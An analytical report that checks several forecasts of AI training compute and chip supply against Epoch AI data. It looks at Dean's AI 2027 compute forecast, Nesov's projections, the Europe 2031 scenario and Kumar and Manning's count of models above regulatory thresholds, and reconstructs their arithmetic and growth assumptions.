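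Dean was right about which supplies would be scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main bottleneck was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory. US chip designers were moving to chips with much more memory, and all three major memory suppliers had effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced wafers to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

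Dean's forecast of 40 million H100e by the end of 2026 may prove too low. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If 2026 adds 2.5 times the 13 million H100e added in 2025, the total will reach about 53 million. The world would then reach 100 million by the end of 2027 even if output grew only 1.4× that year. Growth may be slowing, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

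### Testing the company forecast

Dean forecast that the leading company would use an average of 1 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25–2.19 million). Those estimates imply a 2025 average of about 900,000 if the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, or about 1.06 million if it grew by the same number of chips each month. OpenAI's share of all chips sold grew about 1.5×, as Dean assumed, from just under 6% to just under 9%.

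The total for all five developers is close too. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of the chips sold. Dean gives no total for that date, but growth at a constant percentage rate from 21% at the end of 2024 to 65% at the end of 2027 would also put the share at 31%.

Dean forecast that the leading company's compute would cost $16 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026, though another table in the forecast gives $12.5 billion and $30 billion. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

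### Why the training runs were too large

The forecasts for training runs have been much less accurate. AI 2027 forecast that Agent-0 would use 10^27 FLOP by May 2025 and Agent-1 another 4 × 10^27 by February 2026. The forecast for Agent-1 is about eight times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest publicly known run as of mid-2026.

The world's stock of chips and OpenAI's share of it were both close to the forecast, so the eightfold gap must come from how the company used its chips.

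One problem with the forecast is the share of compute it assigns to research and development. Dean assigned 68% of the leading company's 2025 compute to training, synthetic data, experiments and AI use in research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving customers. If training took the same proportion of research and development compute as in Dean's forecast, it used 29% of the company's total compute instead of 40%. Agent-1 would then have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, still six times as much as Grok 4.

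Most of the gap probably arises because the calculation leaves out how much of the training compute goes into a single model. The forecast puts all of it into one, but in Dean's own breakdown for 2024, the largest pre-training run took only 30% of OpenAI's training compute. At that share, Agent-1 would take 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024, which would reduce the figure much further. If half the fleet did research and development in 2025 and final runs took 9.6% of that half's compute, they used 4.8% of the company's compute, or about 5 × 10^26 FLOP over eight months. The exact match with Grok 4 is a coincidence, since the 9.6% is a share of spending, covers several models and comes from another company and year. But the calculation shows that a fleet of the predicted size is compatible with much smaller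 runs.

Agent-1 would also have been hard to train in one place. It needed 648,000 H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre had about 300,000 in June 2025. Dean expected developers to spread their largest runs over two or three sites.

Undisclosed runs could change this conclusion. A quarter of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^27 FLOP in three months, so an unreported run of that size is quite plausible. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time would have required all of them. Even if the forecast of Agent-1's training compute is several times too high, the forecast of OpenAI's total training compute may be much more accurate.

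### Two forecasts to 2031

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, forecast in 2026 how much compute developers will use to pre-train their largest models. Like Dean, Nesov starts from the hardware, but assumes that a run lasts only three months and, in most years, uses roughly a quarter to a third of the company's capacity. Nesov converts electrical power into a number of chips and assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The 2026 figure, for instance, is based on 200,000 H100s drawing about 300 MW.

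| Year of the model | Power for pre-training | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

Compute grows 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 (3.9× a year) but only 11-fold from 2028 to 2031 (2.2× a year). The slowdown comes from the supply of power and chips. Like Dean, Nesov expects a leading company's capacity to reach 10 GW at the end of 2027. Nesov then expects it to grow only about 1.6× a year, to 40 GW at the end of 2030. Growth is also uneven because it depends on new generations of chips. The fourfold jump in 2029 comes mostly from a switch to Nvidia's Rubin chips, which Nesov expects to perform 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations as the previous generation.

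The model Nesov projects for 2031 would use slightly more compute than Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated to be feasible by 2030. Nesov's near-term figures are far lower than Dean's. In Dean's forecast, Agent-2 would use 2 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2027, more than three times Nesov's figure for a 2027 model. Much of the difference comes from run length, since Dean assumes twelve months and Nesov assumes three. Nesov also counts only pre-training and leaves most of the company's chips for other work. Nesov inferred the 2026 figure from hardware, so it doesn't confirm that anyone has trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP.

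The Europe 2031 compute forecast, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, draws heavily on Dean's method but covers the world's total capacity, not individual training runs. In this forecast, AI data centre capacity grows from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031, with growth slowing from 2.2× a year to 1.25×.

The limit in this forecast is the supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on wafers. The Europe 2031 forecast assumes about 700 will exist by 2031. They could produce chips for 780–870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards, or 390–430 GW if half their capacity went to AI. The projected 370 GW is just below the lower range.

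Because the forecast is in gigawatts, it understates growth in computing capacity. At the low end of EPRI's forecast, chips do 1.33 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, a twelvefold increase in power over five years would mean about 50 times as much computing capacity, or growth of 2.2× a year. The unit also affects national shares. The Europe 2031 forecast gives China 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because its chips use more power for the same work.

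Dean's forecast is also weak on power. Dean expected the world's AI chips to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, half the Europe 2031 figure for the same date, although the chip count was about right. That is roughly 830 watts per H100e, whereas Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply about 1,090 watts. A forecaster who used Dean's figure to convert a planned data centre's power into chips would therefore overestimate its computing capacity by about 30%.

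## From a global total to a number of models: Kumar and Manning's forecast

Dean's calculation ends with the largest models of a single company. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the total compute used for all AI training, then divided it among models of every size. Kumar works at the University of Edinburgh and Manning at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They wanted to know how many models would be covered by rules based on training compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act places requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

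### From the total to a count

The forecast has five steps:

1. Project the compute used for all AI work in each year.
2. Multiply it by the share that goes to training, which is 40% at first and 30% later.
3. Set the largest run at between 5% and 50% of the training total.
4. Divide the rest among smaller models, using a power law fitted to past years.
5. Count the models above each threshold and add up the years.

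In 2023, the training runs on record used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP altogether. The largest took 5 × 10^25, or 37% of the total, and 90% of the total went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. (The paper's percentages for smaller models don't match its own FLOP figures, but those models used little of the total.)

A power law describes how compute divides between large and small models. In its simplest form, the share of compute that goes to models smaller than a fraction x of the largest is

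share = x^k

In 2023, models smaller than a tenth of the largest used 10% of the compute, which gives k = 1. With that exponent, the number of models above a threshold has a short formula:

number of models ≈ (training total ÷ largest run) × ln(largest run ÷ threshold)

For 2023 and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this gives 2.7 × ln(5), or about four models. Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold also has four from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra.

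The rough reconstruction below applies the formula to later years. It assumes that compute grows 4.1× a year (Kumar and Manning's rate), that the training share falls from 40% to 30% in 2027, and that the largest run takes 16% of the total from 2024 onwards. On a logarithmic scale, 16% is the midpoint between 5% and 50%.

| Year | Training total (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 |
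|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.35 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 14 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 23 | 8 |
| 2026 | 9.3 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 32 | 17 |
| 2027 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 39 | 24 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 48 | 33 |
| All years | | | 160 | 82 |

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103–306) and 81 will exceed 10^26 (90% interval: 45–148). The number of new models above a fixed threshold rises every year because the frontier keeps moving further past it. The count is much steadier when the threshold moves with the frontier. They expect 14–16 models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run to that point.

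### Two growth rates that disagree

The growth rate of 4.1× a year is a compromise between two estimates. Kumar and Manning added up the compute of the training runs in Epoch AI's database for each year and found that the sum grew 6.3× a year. Dean's supply-based forecast gave 3.4×. They gave the supply-based figure three times as much weight:

(6.3 + 3 × 3.4) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

The total compute in the database can grow faster than the largest run because the number of large models also rises. Frontier runs grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to 2024, and the number of models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute grew about 11% a year. Multiplying these rates gives 5.9×, close to 6.3×. Frontier runs have grown more slowly since 2018, at 4.2× a year, and the same calculation with that rate gives 4.7×. The 6.3× therefore looks too high for recent years, which supports giving it less weight, though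 the data don't establish that the ratio should be one to three.

The choice greatly affects the total. Over the five years from 2023 to 2028, growth of 3.4× a year multiplies compute by about 450, 4.1× by 1,160 and 6.3× by 9,900. Averaging the growth rates also hides their disagreement without explaining it. If chip supply limits growth to 3.4×, past runs cannot further affect the total. But if developers can keep increasing the sum 6.3× a year by using a larger share of the world's chips for training, the supply of new chips doesn't yet limit them.

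The lower figure, 3.4×, is also a problem because Kumar and Manning treat it as the growth of all AI workloads, but in Dean's published forecast it describes only the leading company. Dean's rate for the whole world is 2.25×, which is much closer to the growth in quarterly chip sales since 2024, 2.5× a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. (Kumar and Manning also swap Dean's growth rates for chip production, 1.65×, and chip efficiency, 1.35×, but this doesn't change the product of the two rates.)

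Replacing 3.4× with 2.25× and keeping the same weights lowers the average from 4.1× to 3.26×. The table shows how the reconstruction above changes with this and the other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in AI compute | Training total in 2028 (FLOP) | Models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.26× (corrected average) | 3.7 × 10^28 | 62 |
| 3.4× (Dean's leading company) | 4.6 × 10^28 | 66 |
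| 4.1× (Kumar and Manning) | 1.2 × 10^29 | 82 |
| 6.3× (database trend) | 1.0 × 10^30 | 122 |

The correction cuts the training total to about a third but removes only a quarter of the models. Across the whole table, the total varies 27-fold and the count only twofold, because the count depends on the logarithm of the largest run. This uncertainty is acceptable to a regulator who needs a rough number of models, but it is too large for forecasting aggregate compute. An accurate count is therefore not good evidence that the total used to produce it is accurate.

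Kumar and Manning's growth rate of 3.4× a year is easier to defend for frontier developers alone than for all AI work. Dean expects the leading companies to have 20–40 times as much compute in December 2027 as in December 2024, which is growth of 2.7–3.4× a year. So 3.4× is a reasonable supply-based growth rate for these companies, at least until their share of the world's chips stops rising.

### What counts as the training share

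The 40% also applies to only one company, since it is Dean's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Frontier training takes a much smaller share of the world's AI compute. By Dean's figures, the five frontier developers used 21% of that compute at the end of 2024. If each put 40% of its compute into training, training took about 8% of the world total. At the end of 2027, they would use 65% of the world's AI compute and put 20% of that into training, or 13% of the world total. So frontier training's share of the world total rises, whereas Kumar and Manning assume that the training share falls by a quarter.

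The starting total is also far too small to represent all AI work. If the 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in recorded runs was 40% of the 2023 total, all AI work that year took about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. One million H100e at 30% utilisation would do 28 times as much in a year, and Dean puts the world's stock at four million by the end of 2023. The calculation projects the compute of publicly known models, and the intermediate estimate for all AI work affects only the projected growth rate.

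For that reason, the exact level of the training share matters less than it seems. A constant share would cancel out, because training compute would grow exactly as fast as the total. The fall from 40% to 30% reduces training compute in the later years by a quarter, compared with a constant 40%.

Kumar and Manning note that the training share is 90% in 2024 in GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy. A forecaster who starts from a count of chips would estimate 2.25 times as much training compute with a 90% share as with a 40% share. For a forecaster who starts from recorded runs, how the share changes over time matters more. If it fell from 90% to 30%, training compute would grow by a factor only one-third as large as the growth factor for total compute.

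Training took 44% of OpenAI's reported spending for 2024, close to Kumar and Manning's 40%. Including research raises the share to 74%, still well short of GATE's 90%. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about 7% of the same spending. A database mostly records the final runs of released models, so neither 40% nor 90% describes the share of compute that went into the models being counted.

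The share could also change in ways that a ratio of 40% to 30% doesn't capture. If companies release more of the models they train, or use less compute on failed runs, recorded training compute can grow even while the share of chips used for training falls.

### How much the largest run takes

The ratio of the largest run to the total has more effect on the count than the growth rate does. Suppose that developers spend 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP on training in 2028, as in the reconstruction. The formula gives these results for different shares:

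| Largest run's share | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 × 10^28 | 13 |
| 20% | 2.4 × 10^28 | 27 |
| 5% | 6 × 10^27 | 82 |

The same total could therefore produce 13 new models or 82, depending on the share of compute the largest run takes. If that run takes a twentieth instead of half, much more remains for other models, and many can be nearly as large.

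The largest run's realistic share of training compute depends on what the total includes. In 2023, the largest recorded run took 37% of the recorded total. But Dean's figures imply that five frontier developers together used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for training in 2024, and the large pre-training run that Dean attributes to OpenAI took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 7.5% of that total. This total includes post-training and runs that never led to a released model. A forecaster who applied the database's 37% to a total estimated from chips would overestimate the largest run by a factor of about five.

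Kumar and Manning's range of 5–50% covers both cases, but it is so wide that even when the total is known, the size of the largest run is uncertain by a factor of ten.

### Testing the method on 2020–2023

Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020–2023 and compared its results with the models on record. This is a fair test of whether a power law divides a given total sensibly, but only a weak one of the forecast for 2028.

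Dean's projection has three-quarters of the weight in the growth rate. Both that projection and the expected fall in the training share begin after the test period ends, so a test on earlier years cannot show that either is wrong.

The test years also contain few models near the thresholds that matter. No model passed 10^25 FLOP until GPT-4 in 2023, so a check at that threshold rests on about four models from one year. If the true total for 2023 had been half as large and the largest run had shrunk with it, the formula would give between two and three models instead of four, a difference that would be hard to tell from chance. The comparison also uses only known models, so it misses compute that developers spent on runs they never disclosed.

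Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) tested a similar forecast, which gives an idea of the likely errors. Its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by five on average across the four highest thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. For comparison, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 17 from 2024. The paper did not test the whole method, because it extended the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving compute from investment.

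### Starting from the largest run instead

Epoch AI's forecast, published a month after Kumar and Manning's, works in the opposite direction, from individual models to a total. It first projects the cost of the hardware for the largest training run, then multiplies by the computing power a dollar buys and by the length of the run to get that run's compute. Next it takes the compute of past models relative to the largest run of their time, adjusts this distribution to give a chosen number of models near the frontier, and draws each year's models from it. It then adds up the models' compute to get the total.

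Epoch AI describes three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the largest model uses about 20% of the compute used by all models together. With that share, the power law used above would put between 11 and 12 models within a factor of ten of the largest. This is almost the same as Epoch AI's 11, so the two methods divide compute among models in much the same way.

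Epoch AI lowered an early version of its forecast because the power needed for all the models together was implausibly high. For the largest run of 2030, it reduced the value of the hardware by a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. The median scenario still needs about 50 GW for training in 2030, half of the roughly 100 GW that Epoch AI expected for all AI. With Kumar and Manning's training share of 30%, only 30 GW would be available for training.

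The cut also moves the median scenario further from a straight extrapolation than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI describes investment as growing about 3× a year and compute 4.6×, but growth from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030 is only about 2.3× a year. Combined with annual gains of 1.3× in price-performance and 1.13× in run length, that gives about 3.4× a year for the compute of the largest run.

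Most of the difference between the two forecasts of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP comes from their dates. Epoch AI expects 10 "by 2026", meaning the start of the year, while Kumar and Manning forecast 24 by the end of 2026, with an interval of 12–38. The 24 should therefore be compared with the 30 models that Epoch AI expects by the start of 2027.

| By the start of | Epoch AI, median (scenario range) | Kumar and Manning, median (interval) |
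|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | |
| 2027 | 30 (10–80) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 80 | |
| 2029 | | 81 (45–148) |
| 2030 | over 200 (about 60–500) | |

The two forecasts agree well for 2027 and then diverge, and Epoch AI's reaches 80 models one year before Kumar and Manning's. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number of notable models grows 18% a year, and by the end of the decade most of those above 10^26 FLOP are well behind the frontier. Epoch AI counts only notable models, and it counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model.

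### The count so far

Epoch AI's most recent full list of models above 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. The reconstruction of Kumar and Manning's forecast gives 18 such models by the end of 2024 and 41 by the end of 2025, so the actual count was roughly in line with the forecast.

The count of 33 models is uncertain. Epoch AI labels only nine of the estimates as high-precision, and eight models have no FLOP figure and are listed because of their performance and their developers' resources. A dozen others have estimates between 1 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and estimates based on benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also names 22 models that are probably below the threshold but could be above it. The list counts OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, although they may share a base model with it.

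Adding up the training compute of the listed models gives a rough check on growth in the total. It grew 3.1× in one year, from about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP for the four models from 2023 to about 3.2 × 10^26 for the 14 models from 2024 with estimates. That is less than Kumar and Manning's 4.1× and about half the database's long-run 6.3×, but three models from 2024 have no estimate, so actual growth was higher. All the growth came from having more models. The largest 2024 run on the list used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the largest 2023 run, and made up 12% of the 2024 total. In the first half of 2025, Grok-3 alone accounted for more than half of the listed compute.

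Above 10^26 FLOP, the forecasts look too high. By mid-2025, the only models listed above that threshold were Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI calls speculative. Grok 4 followed in July, for a total of three known models in 2025. Epoch AI had expected 10 by the end of that year. For Kumar and Manning's median forecast to be correct, 21 more would have to appear by the end of 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but the largest run of 2026 in the reconstruction is three times that size.

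The shortfall may be due more to undisclosed training runs, which a count of known models misses, than to a lack of runs. At 40% utilisation, a tenth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in 17 days.

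## Counting chips and who uses them: Epoch AI's 2026 estimates

A count of known models misses the training runs that developers keep to themselves. Those runs still need chips, and outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist from the revenue that chipmakers report each quarter. In 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the chips sold, the companies that own them and the capacity each frontier developer can use. The capacity estimates come closest to measuring total frontier compute directly, although they include compute for research and serving customers as well as training.

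### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates their number with a simple division:

chips sold = AI hardware revenue × the chip model's share of it ÷ average price

Nvidia publishes the revenue. Epoch AI splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and takes prices from press reports and analysts. A rough version for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 goes as follows:

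1. Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. About 3% of that came from software and cloud services, which leaves $99 billion for hardware.
2. The new Blackwell chips brought in about $11 billion, and the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, about $13 billion. That leaves $75 billion for the H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory.
3. At an average price of $28,200, Nvidia sold about 2.7 million of them.

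Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2024 also add up to 2.7 million chips. The main weakness is the uncertain price per chip, since Epoch AI's range for that year, $25,000–32,000, would give 2.3 to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a coding error that made the prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended, which lowered the count.

Epoch AI's model can be checked against sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Because a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, Huang's figures amount to about 8% more computing capacity than the model's.

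Epoch AI uses different methods for other chips. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue and divides that by a chip price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's margin. It relies mainly on one disclosed sales volume and the size of known data centres for Amazon, and on analysts' estimates for Huawei. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. For most of its intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

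The total reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had estimated more than 15 million, probably because the Nvidia revenue data then available ran only to October. The chip counts in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* support the higher figure. They include 3.4 million chips of the two main Blackwell models, which provide about 40% of the world's capacity. At 2.53 H100e per chip, that share implies a total of about 21 million H100e.

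Epoch AI last updated its sales data in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, so the total a year later was roughly 31 million.

The estimated growth rate depends on which years a forecaster includes. Epoch AI's January data showed total capacity growing 3.3× a year since 2022, but that period includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT. The capacity chipmakers sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown only about 2.5× a year since. Growth in the total follows growth in sales, so it has slowed too. Over three years, capacity would grow 36× at the 3.3× rate and 16× at the 2.5× rate. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, so growth won't necessarily slow further.

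### Converting OpenAI's power into chips

The owners of chips are often not their users. At the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, and Meta owned 2.3 million. OpenAI owned almost none, yet it could use about 1.7 million, while Meta's frontier lab had about 1 million. Computing power can also shift between labs without anyone buying new chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, which SpaceX's own AI lab had used until then.

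OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported that the data centres it used had 0.2 GW of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. It adds 14% to each chip's share of server power to account for other computing equipment.

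| Chip | Power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 926 W | 0.32 | 340 |
| H100 | 1,454 W | 1 | 688 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,211 |

The conversion can be reproduced with only these three chips. The mixes below are round numbers that fit Epoch AI's totals.

| End of | Power | Added during the period, by power | H100e added | Running total | Epoch AI's estimate |
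|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | Half A100, half H100 | 103,000 | 103,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | H100 | 275,000 | 378,000 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | Two-thirds GB200, one-third H100 | 1.35 million | 1.73 million | 1.74 million |

OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years and its computing capacity 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

The early figures are imprecise because OpenAI apparently rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW. A figure of 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and power could have grown by 2.2× to 4.3× during 2024. It is also unclear whether OpenAI counted only computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it counted only computing equipment. If the figures covered whole buildings, OpenAI might have had just over a million H100e at the end of 2025, but the estimate from cloud spending is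 1.64 million, which makes whole buildings less likely.

### The other developers

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 are much less certain for some developers than for others.

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
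| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |
| Sum of medians | 1.5 million | 6.1 million | | |

(The documentation gives SpaceXAI 635,000 for December 2025.)

SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips were in two data centres that SpaceX has described in detail. For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. About half of that probably powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Blackwells. At an average of 865 H100e per megawatt across the fleet, Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e. A rival's memo is weak evidence, and the reported spending doesn't quite fit it. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but it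 spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is that the parent companies use the same kinds of chips for other work. Epoch AI calculates Google DeepMind's compute as

DeepMind's compute = Google's operating chips × (cloud half × DeepMind's share of it + internal half × DeepMind's share of it)

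Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation. Its finance chief said around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside companies but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% of the total (interval 32–67%).

The evidence for those shares is indirect. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category made up mostly of shared AI research, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on all its research and development. But Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and probably needs a lot of compute too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, attributed about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone. If half went to the cloud business, that would leave little for Google's other internal uses.

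Meta had about 1.7 million H100e in operation. It uses many of them to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, and Epoch AI puts the share for Meta's frontier lab at 52%, with an interval of 33–81%. This estimate, which Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy", relies partly on offhand podcast remarks that 50–60% of Meta's chips went to recommendations. Meta had also said that most of its 2025 investment would support its core business, but that total included buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

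Better sales data would therefore not narrow these intervals much. The upper estimate of Meta's owned fleet is only 1.5 times the lower one, but the upper estimate of the lab's share of that fleet is almost 2.5 times the lower one.

The five developers had roughly 5–7.3 million H100e between them, assuming the errors in the individual estimates are independent. Independent errors would make the total somewhat more certain than its parts. If every estimate were wrong in the same direction, the range would be 4.3–8.8 million.

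Their combined capacity grew about 4.2× in 2025, although the estimates for 2024 are rougher. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged 3.3 million H100e over the year. At 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If training used 30–40% of that compute, as the earlier calculations for OpenAI suggest, aggregate frontier training compute in 2025 was around 10^28 FLOP, or twenty times the amount used to train Grok 4.

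### Chips sold and chips in use

A chip counts as sold when the manufacturer records the revenue. It may then go to a company that assembles servers, travel to a data centre and wait there for installation. With steady growth, the operating stock is approximately

operating stock = stock sold ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

When capacity triples every year, even a three-month delay between selling chips and operating them leaves almost a quarter of it idle. Epoch AI uses actual past sales instead of this formula, so its figures for chips operating at the end of 2025 are the totals sold by September or by June.

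| Delay | World's operating chips | Share of the five developers | Share of OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e | 31% | 15% |
| Three months | 16 million | 38% | 18% |
| Six months | 12 million | 51% | 24% |

The 51% is slightly too high, because a longer delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running. Using Epoch AI's low estimates of the two companies' operating fleets reduces the five developers' total to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47%.

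There is little direct evidence on the delay. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 installation took only weeks. But many of Nvidia's GB200 systems stood unused for months in early 2025 because the racks overheated.

Applying one typical delay to every chip can also give the wrong estimate of how many are running. Suppose the stock of chips sold triples every year, and two-thirds of chips wait a year before starting work while the rest start immediately. Then 56% of all chips sold are running, but a forecaster who applied the typical one-year delay to all of them would estimate 33%. The delay matters less as growth slows. A three-month delay leaves 24% of capacity idle when the stock grows 3× a year and 21% when it grows 2.6×.

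### How long the frontier can outgrow the world

The shares matter for forecasts because the frontier has been growing faster than the world's supply of chips. In Epoch AI's illustration of May 2026, where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 4× a year against the world's 3×, their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

This is not a forecast, and small changes in the growth rates greatly alter how soon the share doubles or reaches 80%.

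| OpenAI and Anthropic | World | Share doubles to 40% after | Share reaches 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 3.5× | 2.6× | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |
| 3× | 3× | Never | Never |

The latest estimate is that the world's capacity grows 2.6× a year, which brings the limit closer if the two companies can keep quadrupling theirs, though it is less clear that they can. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute each year, in line with past improvements in chips' cost-effectiveness, OpenAI's capacity would grow 3.9× a year. But Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026. If OpenAI had to pay that increase on all its compute, tripling its budget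 would buy only 2.3 times as much, and its share of the world's chips would fall. Anthropic's capacity would grow faster than the world's in either case.

The limit is nearer when all five developers are counted. They start with 38% of operating chips and would reach 80% in 2.6 years if their compute grows 4× a year while the total grows 3×. They are also unlikely to get all the remaining chips, because about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, and Google and Meta have profitable uses for much of theirs.

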